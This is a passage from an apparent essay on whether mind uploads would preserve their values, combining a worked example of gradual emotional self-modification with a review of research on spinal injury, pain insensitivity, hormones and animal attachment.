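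Schwitzgebel notes that moral ideas can fail in the same way as feelings. "One person, one vote" makes sense only if people can't split into a million copies the day before an election and merge again the day after. An upload might value fair elections as much as ever but not know what would make an election fair.

People already manage their emotions to some extent, as when they sit still for the dentist, and they have revised many rules that stopped working. Bakker acknowledges that his argument gives no way to predict which changes would do harm. He suggests that even an ability as innocent as erasing painful memories might destroy us, and adds, "Who knows?" This uncertainty supports going slowly, but not the conclusion that every change would end badly.

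### Twenty small steps

Suppose an upload works in a hospital and finds other people's pain very distressing. She lowers that distress by 5 percent. She can now sit with a screaming patient for longer, and she approves of the change. She then does the same thing again, nineteen more times. After n steps, the distress she has left is

distress = 0.95ⁿ × the original level

| Step | Distress left | Change since the step before | Change since the start |
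|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | −5% | −5% |
| 4 | 81% | −5% | −19% |
| 5 | 77% | −5% | −23% |
| 10 | 60% | −5% | −40% |
| 20 | 36% | −5% | −64% |

She never makes a change she would call large, yet she ends with about 36 percent of her original distress. She might have refused immediately if someone had offered her the whole change on the first day.

This assumes that she always cuts her distress by the same proportion. In the cycle that Schwitzgebel describes, she would become less reluctant as she went along. If her cuts grew as her distress fell, so that she cut by 10 percent instead of 5 when half the distress was left, each step would remove 5 percent of the original amount, and she would reach zero at the twentieth step.

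A nurse who reduces her distress at suffering may still care about her patients as much as ever, because distress is not itself a value. Surgeons, for example, have to stay calm while they operate. On Byrnes's account, sympathy also gives people a motive to look away from suffering, so the first few reductions might make her a better nurse. But if her distress was part of what renewed her care, her care would fade too, and she would have weakened the feeling that might have helped her notice.

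Bostrom and Sandberg's question would have given her reason for caution at the first step. She would have had to ask why people have not evolved to be less troubled by the pain of others. The answer is probably that this distress makes them help their children and friends, and she would want to keep that effect.

### Who could judge the result

The woman at step twenty is content, but her contentment can't settle whether the changes damaged her values, because they also altered the judgment she uses to assess them. A woman whose makers had made her approve of everything would be just as content. Yudkowsky warns in *Changing Emotions* that someone who makes the wrong change to her emotions won't want to change back.

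Her earlier self is also an imperfect judge. Blackford observes that if our ancestors had foreseen how many sexual taboos and reasons for going to war we would abandon, they might have tried to stop us and succeeded. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whom he quotes, asks whether someone facing such a choice should go by her preferences before the experience or after it. If neither set of preferences is reliable alone, a good test has to draw on both.

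Prior consent is the simplest safeguard. Before the first step, the woman could decide whether she accepts the whole fall to 36 percent, which is very different from agreeing to a 5 percent fall twenty times. She could also set a limit, such as a total fall of no more than 20 percent, which would stop her after the fourth step. But she would be consenting to something she had never experienced, and she might set the limit in the wrong place.

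An upload could also keep an earlier self as a judge. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests leaving an unmodified version behind to examine the modified one and undo the change if necessary. How well this works depends heavily on which earlier version is the judge. Suppose each step lowers some trait by 5 percent, and the judge accepts any fall of up to 20 percent from her own level. The original self would object at step five, but a judge who is always the version from four steps ago would see a fall of about 19 percent each time and never object, however far the process went.

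The original could be as mistaken as the ten-year-old who dreads growing up, and a more intelligent successor might be able to fool her. The commenter says the scheme would work much better if the modified version stayed honest about what she was like, but the change might damage her honesty. The commenter also wants later versions to be able to rewrite the rules, because otherwise the checks would become a stupid formality, but that would let the changed woman abolish the check on herself. Replacing a modified person with a backup also raises an ethical difficulty. Yudkowsky describes it as murder, though one of his readers thought of it as a wasted day that she wouldn't remember.

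A better test is possible if the change can be reversed without erasing the woman's memories. Suppose someone returns her distress to its original level after step twenty, and she looks back on how she treated her patients. People do something similar when they stop taking a medicine and think about how they behaved on it. She has now experienced both conditions, which brings her closer to the well-acquainted judge in Bostrom's theory of value. If she approved of the change while it lasted and still approves after it is reversed, that is much better evidence than either verdict alone.

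It would not be perfect, since her memories of those months might feel flat or strange to a brain that has changed back. She would also have to agree in advance that someone may restore her even if she later objects, which gives whoever controls the restoration great power over her. The two verdicts might also conflict if the altered woman is content and the restored woman is horrified. In that case, there is a practical reason to side with the restored woman for the time being, because she can still decide to lower her distress again, whereas the altered woman might never choose to raise it.

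## Whether people who lose bodily signals come to care about different things

Nobody has been uploaded, but injury and illness have cut some people off from some of the signals their bodies used to send to their brains. If people need those signals to maintain their values, these patients should gradually come to care about different things, and those who have lost more signals should change more. If people need the signals only while they are learning to care about things, adults who lose them should stay much the same, and only people who never had them should differ.

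Most of the research measures only how strongly people feel fear or anger, because it grew out of an old dispute about what emotions are.

### The dispute about where feelings come from

In 1884 the psychologist William James argued that the sight of a bear directly causes bodily changes, such as a pounding heart, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur is the emotion" (quoted in *Understanding Emotions*). Most people assume the reverse, that fear makes the heart pound. The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory a year later, with more emphasis on the circulation of the blood, so psychologists call it the James–Lange theory. It implies that someone who could not sense her body might know that the bear was dangerous without feeling afraid. Damasio's theory of somatic markers extends the idea to decisions, so her choices might change too.

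The physiologist Walter Cannon objected in the 1920s to the idea that emotions depend on feedback from the body. He noted that cats still behaved emotionally without a sympathetic nervous system, the network of nerves that speeds up the heart and raises the hair in an emergency. Weisfeld and Goetz (2013), in *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, add that much of the feedback from the organs takes several seconds, which is too slow to explain sudden fear. They also point out that exercise makes the heart race without causing any particular emotion.

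A cat can hiss without feeling angry, so its behaviour could not show what it felt, but people with spinal cord injuries can describe their feelings.

### Spinal injuries and the strength of feeling

A complete spinal cord injury blocks signals travelling up the cord from below it, so an injury in the neck cuts off much more of the body than one in the lower back. Pecchinenda, Gonzalez Pizzio and colleagues (2022), in *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, stress the importance of the sixth thoracic segment, in the chest part of the cord. Injuries there or higher disrupt the sympathetic nerves enough to upset the control of heart rate and blood pressure.

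For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) interviewed 25 men who had lived with spinal cord injuries for 2 to 17 years, five at each of five levels of injury from the neck to the base of the spine. Hohmann asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before his injury and a comparable one from afterwards, and to say how the feelings differed.

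| Feeling | Weaker after injury | No change | Stronger after injury | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |

Men with injuries in the neck or upper chest generally described the largest losses. One of them was alone in bed when he dropped a lit cigarette where he couldn't reach it. He eventually put it out, and he knew he could have burned to death, but he had not felt afraid. He said that when he got angry, he was "thinking mad, not shaking mad". The three men who had become more fearful all had injuries at the base of the spine. They walked with crutches or an artificial leg, and they talked about falling, which was a new danger for them.

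The rise in sentimentality is harder to reconcile with James's theory. Nearly all the men choked up more easily at goodbyes, in church or at the cinema, and the level of the injury made no clear difference. Hohmann suggested that they might be mildly depressed, or that adjusting to a disability had made them more aware of tender feelings.

Hohmann was paraplegic himself and knew all the men. An earlier interviewer, who was not disabled, had found few changes in a group that included some of the same patients. These patients told Hohmann that they had misled the earlier interviewer because they did not want him to think them odd. They may have been franker with Hohmann, but he also expected to find weaker emotions, and they may have sensed this.

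Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991) tried to avoid this problem in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*. Trained assistants interviewed 37 patients in the Netherlands. For each experience, the patients marked which statements on a list applied. Some statements were about the body, such as having shaky hands, and others were about the mind, such as wanting someone's comfort.

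Twenty-three patients could recall comparable frights from before and after their injury. On average they marked 10.8 mental statements for the earlier fright and 13.1 for the later one. They marked an average of 7.6 bodily statements both times, although patients with higher injuries reported fewer bodily sensations. Anger changed little. When the researchers asked all the patients directly about five emotions, the average answers on 18 of 20 scales leaned towards more emotion after the injury. Among the 14 patients with neck injuries, who had lost the most feedback, 16 scales leaned that way. Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988) had also found that people with spinal injuries could still have intense emotions, and that many felt some of them more strongly than before.

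Bermond and colleagues suggest that Hohmann's instructions may explain much of the disagreement. A man who picks a memorable fright from the first thirty years of his life, and then looks for a similar one in the last five, will probably find a milder one with or without a spinal injury. At the end of their study, they also told the patients that most theories of emotion give bodily feedback an important role, and about a fifth then changed their minds about how emotional they had become. A patient may conclude that she feels less fear if she thinks of fear as a racing heart, but just as much if she thinks of it as dread.

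Some patients also described emotional sensations in body parts they could no longer feel. These resemble phantom sensations in missing limbs, and they suggest that the brain can produce some bodily feeling without input from the body. Damasio's "as-if body loop" would work similarly. An upload without a body model might therefore still feel her stomach sink, at least for a while.

Later studies have not settled the dispute. Pistoia, Carolei and Sacco (2015), in *Contribution of interoceptive information to emotional processing*, compared 10 people who had high spinal injuries with 20 healthy people. The patients recognised fear and anger in photographs of faces as well as the healthy group did, but they had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and infuriating scenes. They apparently struggled to identify the emotion, since they rated its intensity about the same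 as the healthy group did.

In *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, a commentary on that study, Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016) point out that the researchers could not tie the difficulty to a missing bodily response because they did not record heart rate or sweating. About a third of people with spinal injuries have both nerve pain and a mood disorder, and all have had to cope with a huge change in their lives. Lucci and colleagues recommend a comparison group of people who have suffered another serious loss, such as the removal of a breast or prostate. According to Pecchinenda and colleagues, 60 percent of people with spinal injuries have some cognitive impairment, and unstable blood pressure seems to be one cause.

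### What the injured men wanted

None of these studies gave the patients a values questionnaire like Schwartz's. A weaker feeling also does not have to mean a different value. The man who put out his cigarette was calm, but he still wanted to live, because otherwise he would have let it burn.

Hohmann's interviews give the best clues to what the men cared about. One man with an upper chest injury had been unfaithful to both his previous wives. He no longer wanted to be, and he said sex would be meaningless with a woman he did not really care for. A man with a neck injury had gone to bed with a stranger and felt nothing. Pleasing someone he cared about was what mattered to him. Their sexual drive had weakened a great deal, but their affection had not, and it may have become more important to them.

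That is some evidence against the idea that care for a partner depends on physical desire. But the typical man in the study was also 11 years older than when he was injured, and some had married in the meantime. One husband told Hohmann that being married made it hard to say what had happened to his feelings. Another man, with an injury lower in the chest, said he had probably never cared about anyone but himself, so now that he had no drive, sex meant nothing to him.

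Changes in how the men dealt with anger are just as hard to interpret. Several had stopped getting into fights. One said he now had time to think before he reacted, which fits a loss of bodily arousal. But another said he had become cautious because he knew he could no longer look after himself, so his restraint might have vanished if he had recovered his strength.

The man who had slept with a stranger also told Hohmann that he still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, though without the old heat. He explained that people take advantage of anyone who never makes a fuss, so his outbursts may not show that his sense of justice had survived the loss of feeling. Hohmann thought such outbursts might be learned reactions with little feeling behind them. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, describes a way to tell whether an animal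 is acting from habit or pursuing a goal. Researchers let the animal eat until it is full and then see whether it still works for food. If it does, it is acting from habit. The equivalent test for this man would be to see whether he still objected to an injustice when protesting could not benefit him or anyone else.

### Spinal injuries and empathy

Studies of empathy come closer to measuring a value, because they measure concern for other people. *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues, 2019) compared 20 patients, most with neck injuries, with 20 healthy people of the same age, sex and education. The researchers expected the patients to have blunted empathy. Both groups looked at photographs of people in pleasant, neutral and distressing scenes, and rated how strongly they felt for the person and how aroused the picture made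 them.

The two groups gave similar ratings. The patients correctly identified about 8 of 20 neutral scenes, compared with 11 for the healthy group. On a questionnaire about everyday behaviour, the patients scored higher for trying to see things from another person's point of view, averaging 24.6 against 21.2. Guadagni and colleagues suspect that the patients were making up for missing bodily signals by thinking harder about what other people were going through.

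On empathic concern, which covers sympathy and compassion, the patients averaged 26.1 and the healthy group 27.5, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But a study of this size could easily miss a real loss. Given how much the scores varied, the true gap would have had to be about 3.5 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Patients who had lived longer with their injuries felt less for the people in the pleasant pictures, a strong correlation of −0.67. This may look like compassion gradually weakening without bodily signals, but the response to suffering should then have weakened too, and there was no such relationship for distressing pictures. The researchers also tested each patient only once, between one month and 42 years after the injury, so the long-injured patients may have differed from the others all along.

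*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. People with complete spinal cord injuries at chest level scored lower than healthy people on empathic concern and on taking another person's point of view. The study used the same questionnaire as Guadagni and colleagues. It links the low scores to chronic pain, which seemed to make people less inclined to respond helpfully to others.

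The height of the injury can't explain the conflict, because the patients in the 2019 study mostly had higher injuries and yet showed more empathy. The completeness of the injury might explain it. Thirteen of those 20 patients kept some sensation or movement below the injury, so some of them may have lost less than a person with a complete injury lower down. Pain is at least as plausible an explanation. If pain, rather than the loss of bodily signals, reduced patients' concern for others, an upload without pain might become more considerate.

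### Losing arousal, or the brain regions that register it

In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that run the body's automatic functions degenerate, usually in middle age or later. A patient can still feel her skin and move her limbs, but her body no longer responds normally to a shock, so her brain has much less arousal to detect.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose cards from several decks, some of which pay well at first but lose money overall. Damasio and others found that people with damage to one part of the frontal cortex keep choosing the bad decks and, unlike healthy players, do not start to sweat beforehand. If good decisions depend on such bodily warnings, patients with pure autonomic failure should also do badly, but Weisfeld and Goetz report that six of them did better than healthy players.

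This is some evidence against the view that choices need live signals from the body, though it fits an as-if loop that the patients' brains had learned over decades. There were also only six patients, and avoiding a bad deck of cards doesn't show that a person cares about anyone. Lecture notes from Le Moyne College cite the same disease as evidence that bodily arousal matters for emotional feeling. Both conclusions could be true if the disease dulls emotion but leaves decisions intact.

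The brain also has to register the signals that arrive. The insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, receives much of the information about the state of the body, and many researchers have thought it essential to feeling. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man who had lost most of his insula on both sides, along with much of two other regions that brain scans link to emotion. He still found pain unpleasant. This one case shows that a person can suffer despite such damage, but it leaves open whether he had stopped caring about other things.

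Damage to the right somatosensory cortex, which maps sensations from the body, can have the reverse effect. The Le Moyne notes describe people with this damage whose bodies still react to emotional music as usual, but who feel very little. So even a perfect body model would be of little use to an upload if the scan had missed the part of her brain that processes its signals.

### Wellbeing in locked-in syndrome

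Locked-in syndrome results from damage to the brainstem that leaves a person awake and thinking but almost completely paralysed, often able to communicate only by moving their eyes. It is the closest medical condition to the popular picture of a mind without a body, but the comparison is imperfect because many patients can still feel their bodies even though they can barely move them.

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one (54 percent) replied, and 65 of them gave usable ratings of their wellbeing, on a scale from the worst period of their lives to the best period before they fell ill. Forty-seven of the 65 described themselves as happy. Seven percent wished for euthanasia, but 58 percent did not want doctors to revive them if their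 hearts stopped.

The share of members who were happy could be anywhere from 28 percent, if everyone who gave no usable answer was unhappy, to 89 percent, if they were all happy. The survey also missed patients who had died, had no means of communicating or had never joined the association.

Happiness can also be high after spinal injury. NEJM Clinician summarises a study in which 30 men with long-standing spinal injuries rated their quality of life higher than 11 uninjured men rated theirs. These findings make it less likely that losing bodily signals or control leaves people indifferent to everything, since someone who cared about nothing would have little to be happy about. But they can't show that people still care about the same things, because a man who replaced his love of sailing with a love of chess might be just as content. The answers about resuscitation are more direct evidence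 of what people value, but someone who still cares about her life might refuse it because she fears further brain damage.

### People who have never felt pain

Most of these patients grew up with ordinary bodies, so they could have learned to care about the things they still care about before they lost the signals. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, by contrast, have never felt pain from a cut or a broken bone. If people had to feel pain before they could care about it in others, we would expect people with this condition not to care about other people's pain.

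The condition is extremely rare. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes one genetic form that affects fewer than 30 known people. They have normal intelligence and can feel touch, heat and vibration, but as children they are covered in bruises, cuts and scalds because without pain they don't learn to be careful.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared people with congenital insensitivity to pain with healthy people. From written descriptions, the patients judged how painful situations would be as well as the healthy people did, and they were just as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of accidents in which they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower and found the videos less upsetting than healthy people did. Patients who were more empathic in general rated the pain in the videos higher, while empathy made no such difference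 among healthy people.

It seems that a person who has never felt pain can still care about other people's pain, but she may miss it unless someone tells her. Most people wince when a colleague who is hiding a twisted ankle steps off the kerb, because they know how it would feel. Someone who has never felt pain has to work out that he is hurting or see it in his face, and she has to be interested enough to look.

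Nicolas Danziger and colleagues later scanned the brains of 13 people with the condition and 13 healthy people while they watched injuries and pained faces. The British Psychological Society reports that the sight of pain activated the insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex even in the patients, who had never felt pain. They had no pain of their own to replay, so the activity can't be a sign of replayed pain, which is how many researchers had interpreted it in observers. It may instead reflect alarm at seeing someone in danger. *Walking a fine line* adds that patients with more emotional empathy showed more activity in regions near the midline of the brain. *Pain suffering and the self* cites the same kind of research as evidence that images of bodily damage can distress people who lack the early processing of pain.

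This is the best human evidence that people can come to care about one kind of suffering without having felt it. It does not extend to a mind that never had a body, because people who feel no physical pain still get hungry, lose their breath, and grieve, and they grow up with parents who comfort them. They may learn from those experiences what it is to feel bad, and then use that to understand what a broken bone is like for someone else.

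### Changing the signals in mice

Injuries change so much at once that studies of patients can't cleanly isolate what one signal does. In animals, researchers can alter one signal without changing the rest of the body.

Hsueh and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, made the heart muscle of mice respond to light and fitted the mice with a small harness whose light could drive the heart at up to 900 beats per minute. A racing heart made the mice behave more anxiously, but only in situations that already involved some risk. The effect shrank when the researchers silenced the back part of the insula.

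James was therefore partly right, since a change that began in the heart altered how the mice behaved. But the brain also had to judge the situation dangerous. An upload whose simulated heart beat slightly too fast might be calm at home but needlessly timid whenever she had to take a risk, and she might mistake her timidity for good judgement.

Bagur, Lefort and colleagues (2021), in *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, tested whether feedback from the body starts fear or keeps it going. They trained mice to expect a shock after a sound, and the next day the sound alone made the mice freeze. While freezing, a mouse breathes slowly and regularly, about four times a second. Air moving through its nose carries this rhythm to the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, which passes it on to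 the prefrontal cortex.

In one experiment the researchers removed the olfactory bulbs, and in another they used light to scramble the bulbs' rhythm while the sound was playing. Both reduced freezing. To find out how, they described the behaviour with two probabilities, the chance that a moving mouse keeps moving and the chance that a frozen mouse stays frozen. If the second probability is p at each moment, then on average

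length of a freeze = 1 / (1 − p)

If p falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the average freeze shrinks from ten moments to five, even though the mouse is just as ready to freeze. In the experiments, mice with a disrupted rhythm likewise began to freeze as readily as before but stopped sooner, and under the scrambling light no freeze lasted longer than 30 seconds.

An earlier study found that mice froze more when a drug destroyed the lining of the nose. Bagur and colleagues saw a similar trend when they repeated the experiment, but the drug also made the mice lose weight and suppressed their dreaming sleep, so the researchers did not trust the result.

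These mice show sustaining dependence over seconds, since the brain can start a fear response without the rhythm of breathing but needs that rhythm to maintain the response for long. It is unknown whether something similar is true of loyalty or compassion over years. Freezing is not a value, and people renew their commitments in many ways that don't involve breathing.

### What an upload would lose that these patients keep

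Byrnes cited lifelong quadriplegics to argue that love does not need the body, and the evidence mostly supports him. But even the most severely injured patients keep far more of their bodily signals than an upload without a body model would.

| Person | What she has lost or never had | What still reaches her brain | Did she grow up with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a complete neck injury | Spinal signals from most of the body | Signals from the vagus nerve, the blood and the head | Usually yes |
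| Someone with pure autonomic failure | Much of the body's automatic arousal | Ordinary sensation and chemicals in the blood | Yes |
| Someone with locked-in syndrome | Control of nearly all her muscles | Often a good deal of sensation, and chemicals in the blood | Usually yes |
| Someone born without pain | Pain from injury | Nearly everything else | No |
| An upload without a body model | Every bodily signal | Nothing, unless her makers supply it | Yes |

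A broken neck does not cut off the signals that reach the brain through the vagus nerve or the blood. If a woman's affection for her family depends on those signals, she would keep it after the injury but lose it if she were uploaded without them.

In another respect, the patients have been through more than an upload would, since many live with pain and all have had to rebuild their lives. When a patient comes to feel less sympathy for others, the cause may be these troubles rather than the lost signals. An upload could lose the same signals without these troubles.

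Patients who lose bodily signals also usually come to need other people more. If MacIntyre is right, daily contact with carers may have sustained the patients' concern for others even if losing bodily signals was weakening it. An upload would lose those signals too, but it would need other people less and would not have that daily contact with carers.

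## How much hormones change what people want

Hormones still reach the brain after a broken neck, so we can learn little from such injuries about an upload whose makers left out the hormones or got the amounts wrong. Better evidence comes from people who take or suppress hormones, and from animals whose brains can't respond to a particular hormone.

### How a hormone acts on the brain

A hormone affects only cells that have a receptor for it, a protein whose shape fits the hormone. Oxytocin and the gut hormones are chains of amino acids that attach to receptors on the outside of a cell. This makes a brain cell more or less likely to fire within seconds or minutes.

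Testosterone, oestrogen and cortisol are steroids, small fatty molecules that can pass through the cell's outer membrane. Inside the cell they bind to receptors that attach to DNA and turn the activity of particular genes up or down. The cell then makes more of some proteins and less of others, including some of its receptors for other chemicals. These changes take hours or days to build up and can last after the hormone has gone. Steroids also have some faster effects that don't depend on changing gene activity.

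Either way, the hormone changes how strongly brain cells respond to something else. A rise in testosterone might make the sight of someone attractive more rewarding to a man, without giving him any new idea of what to want. According to Byrnes's theory, many such rewards could teach his brain a lasting desire, so a hormone that acts for years might change values that it couldn't change in a few hours.

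Hormones also influence which brain cells survive and how they connect while the brain is still growing, before birth and again at puberty. Much of the result is permanent. A scan of an adult's brain would capture these effects, because by then they are part of its structure. Short-term effects, by contrast, need a continuing supply of the hormone.

### One dose of testosterone

Many people associate testosterone with selfishness and risk-taking. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short rise in the hormone changes such behaviour in 1,000 men aged 18 to 45 at three sites in Ontario, Canada. Half the men put a gel containing 11 milligrams of testosterone in their noses and half used a placebo gel, without knowing which they had. In earlier research, the same dose had raised blood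 testosterone by 60 to 80 percent within half an hour. After 30 minutes, the men made a series of choices for real money.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the trust game, one player can send up to $10 to another, the researchers triple the amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of $10 to give away. The men also chose between lotteries, decided whether to earn a fixed rate for a task or compete for a prize, and donated to a charity. The researchers multiplied the donations by different amounts to vary how much the charity received for each dollar given.

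The researchers had preregistered nine hypotheses, which means they published their predictions and methods before looking at the data. This stopped them from searching the results afterwards for anything that looked significant.

| Measure | Predicted effect of testosterone | Difference from placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game | Higher | +5.5 cents (−8.5 to +19.4) |
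| Unfair offers rejected | More | +1.5 percentage points (−2.6 to +5.6) |
| Money sent in the trust game | Less | +7.8 cents (−23.5 to +39.2) |
| Share of the tripled money sent back | More | +0.4 percentage points (−1.5 to +2.2) |
| Money given in the dictator game | Less | −3.7 cents (−29.6 to +22.3) |
| Men who chose to compete | More | +1.9 percentage points (−4.1 to +7.9) |
| Score for willingness to take risks | Higher | +0.019 (−0.011 to +0.050) |
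| Score for dislike of losses | Lower | +0.032 (−0.096 to +0.159) |
| Sensitivity to the price of giving (higher score means less sensitive) | Less sensitive | −1.9 (−6.9 to +3.1) |

The data supported none of the nine predictions. Six of the differences were in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce six or more about a quarter of the time.

A null result is only informative if the trial could have detected a real effect. Researchers often measure effects as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread among individuals. With n people in each group, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

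d = (z + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Here z is 2.81 for the strict significance threshold that Dreber and colleagues chose and 1.96 for the usual one. With 500 men in each group and the strict threshold, the formula gives 0.23, which is a small effect. If testosterone raised giving by that much, a man who had taken it would give more than a man on placebo in only about 56 of 100 random pairings.

The earlier trials that reported significant effects had between 24 and 118 participants. Even at the usual significance threshold, an effect must be at least 0.52 standard deviations for a trial with 118 people in two equal groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 24 people, the effect must be at least about 1.1 standard deviations. Some of these trials tested each person with both testosterone and placebo, which makes smaller effects easier to detect, but they were still small, and significant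 results from small trials are more likely to be flukes.

The studies also contradicted one another. One reported that testosterone made men's offers in the ultimatum game less generous, and another that it made women's offers more generous. In the trial with women, those who believed they had taken testosterone made lower offers, whether or not they had. Dreber and colleagues saw a hint of the same pattern, about a fifth as large. Some people may behave more selfishly because they expect testosterone to make them selfish.

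*Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?* (2026) also failed to confirm an earlier finding, from a trial with 243 men, that testosterone lowers scores on the cognitive reflection test. Questions on this test have a tempting wrong answer, so people need to check their first thought to score well. For the new trial, researchers who disagreed about the claim worked together and tested 1,000 men. Those given testosterone scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They were also less confident in their answers, although the researchers had expected them to be more confident.

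These results are good reasons to doubt that ordinary rises in testosterone make men greedy or reckless. If an upload's simulated testosterone briefly ran 70 percent too high, he would probably treat strangers much as before. But both trials included only men and measured them soon after a single dose. The same dose has affected aggression in other studies, so a null result for generosity doesn't mean the hormone had no effect.

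### Months and years of changed hormones

Experiments that last for weeks have also found little. Dreber and colleagues cite a trial in which 200 menopausal women took testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks. The groups did not differ on a range of economic tasks. In *Effects of testosterone enanthate on aggression, risk-taking, competition, mood* (Lieberman, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), 50 men spent 28 days exercising hard and eating too little, which lowers testosterone. Weekly testosterone injections kept 24 of them near their normal level. The two groups did not differ consistently in aggression, risk-taking, competitiveness or mood. But by the formula above, a trial of that size could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.8.

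Researchers can also compare people whose natural hormone levels differ. Hair stores a record of these levels as it grows. In *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, Massaccesi, Johnson-Ferguson and colleagues (2024) used hair samples to estimate testosterone levels over three months in 1,002 young adults in Zurich. Those with more testosterone for their sex were a little less likely to trust a stranger with money and reported slightly more aggression. Neither link remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as hair colour, contraceptives and drug use. Testosterone had no clear relation to giving, cooperation or how often people said they helped others.

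Much larger changes occur in gender-affirming hormone therapy. Transgender men take testosterone, and transgender women take oestrogen, usually with a drug that suppresses testosterone or blocks its effects. In *Early biopsychological changes during masculinizing gender-affirming hormone therapy* (Fiala, Kestlerova and colleagues, 2026), 30 people started testosterone, and their levels of it rose an average of elevenfold over four months. Their anxiety fell and their quality of life improved, but there was no comparison group, and the improvements were not correlated with the size of the hormonal changes.

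*A systematic review of psychosocial functioning changes after gender-affirming hormone therapy* (Doyle, Lewis and Barreto, 2023) covers 46 studies. In the European Network for the Investigation of Gender Incongruence (ENIGI), clinics in five cities have followed a group of patients for up to three years. The group included 2,672 people when Cocchetti, Romani and colleagues (2022) reviewed its findings in *The ENIGI Study*.

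| Measure | Transgender women | Transgender men |
|---|---|---|
| Depression and distress | Fell in most studies | Fell in most studies |
| Sexual desire | Fell in the first three months, then rose above its starting level | Many reported a rise in the first year, with no clear change in the long term |
| Emotional life | More expressive in some studies, with some mood swings | Weaker feelings, both good and bad, in some studies |
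| Readiness to show anger | Rose in two small, early studies | Rose in three studies within seven months |
| Intensity of anger | No lasting change | No lasting change |
| Sexual orientation | No change | No change |

A large change in adult hormones altered how much people wanted sex, at least for a while, but not whom they were attracted to. This fits the idea that much of what a person desires is already in the brain by adulthood, while hormones affect how strongly she desires it.

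Mood changed less than many people would expect. In *Positive and Negative Affect Changes during Gender-Affirming Hormonal Treatment* (2021), Matthys, Defreyne and colleagues followed 873 ENIGI patients who rated feelings such as enthusiasm and alertness on a scale from 10 to 40. Over three months the typical score fell from 33 to 31 in transgender women and from 33 to 28 in transgender men, and the men's score reached 25 at 18 months. After three years neither group's score differed significantly from its starting level, although fewer people remained in the analysis. Changes in feeling were unrelated to changes in hormone levels.

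The effects of hormones are hard to separate from everything else that happens in these years. People's appearance changes, others treat them differently, and they get something they may have wanted for a long time. Only 12 of the 40 quantitative studies in the review accounted for body image, and only two for stigma. Doyle and colleagues also suggest that some people may describe themselves in line with stereotypes. For example, a man on testosterone might report feeling less because he expects to.

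The review describes no study that gave patients a values questionnaire like Schwartz's or measured their self-control or impulsiveness. The closest evidence comes from 23 transgender men in Germany and Switzerland who scored as more agreeable and outgoing after three and six months, and from a study of young people that found no difference in close friendships. This evidence is too limited to rule out a change in values, but it doesn't suggest that people come to care less about others.

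Some prostate cancers need testosterone to grow, so doctors treat them by reducing the hormone to a small fraction of its normal level. Most patients lose much of their sexual desire, and many have hot flushes, tiredness or low mood. Research on these patients has concentrated on these symptoms, which can also come from age or the cancer itself. A man may grieve for his lost desire because he still wants to be sexually close to his wife. His grief would then be a sign that he values that intimacy as much as ever.

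Pregnancy raises oestrogen and progesterone far above their usual levels, and both drop steeply within days of birth. Brain scans of women before and after a first pregnancy showed a loss of some grey matter in regions that help people understand one another, and much of the difference remained two years later. Many new mothers also say that their priorities have changed completely. Looking after a baby could explain some of that change, since fathers and adoptive parents also reorganise their lives around a child without having been pregnant. Pregnancy may prepare a woman to care for a child, as it prepares a rat to care for its pups, but much of the change may come from contact with the child.

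### Oxytocin and attachment

Prairie voles are North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together, which few mammals do. They prefer to huddle with their partners and often attack strangers. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (Nuccio, Grippo and Singh, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers infused oxytocin into the brains of female voles. The females came to prefer a male they had met, but not if they also received a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors. For decades, results like these suggested that voles could not bond without oxytocin.

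Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* by editing the receptor's gene. They bred three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptors and housed each animal with a normal partner for a week. Males and females from all three lines then preferred their partners to strangers, and they also looked after their pups. Some mothers raised litters to weaning, though their pups were lighter than usual. Mice without the receptor, by contrast, can't release milk, and their pups die soon after birth.

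The researchers suggest two explanations for the conflict with the earlier work. The blocking drugs may have affected other receptors, or the edited voles' brains may have developed another way to bond because they never had the receptor. The team found no rise in oxytocin or the closely related hormone vasopressin, but the voles' brains could have adjusted in subtler ways.

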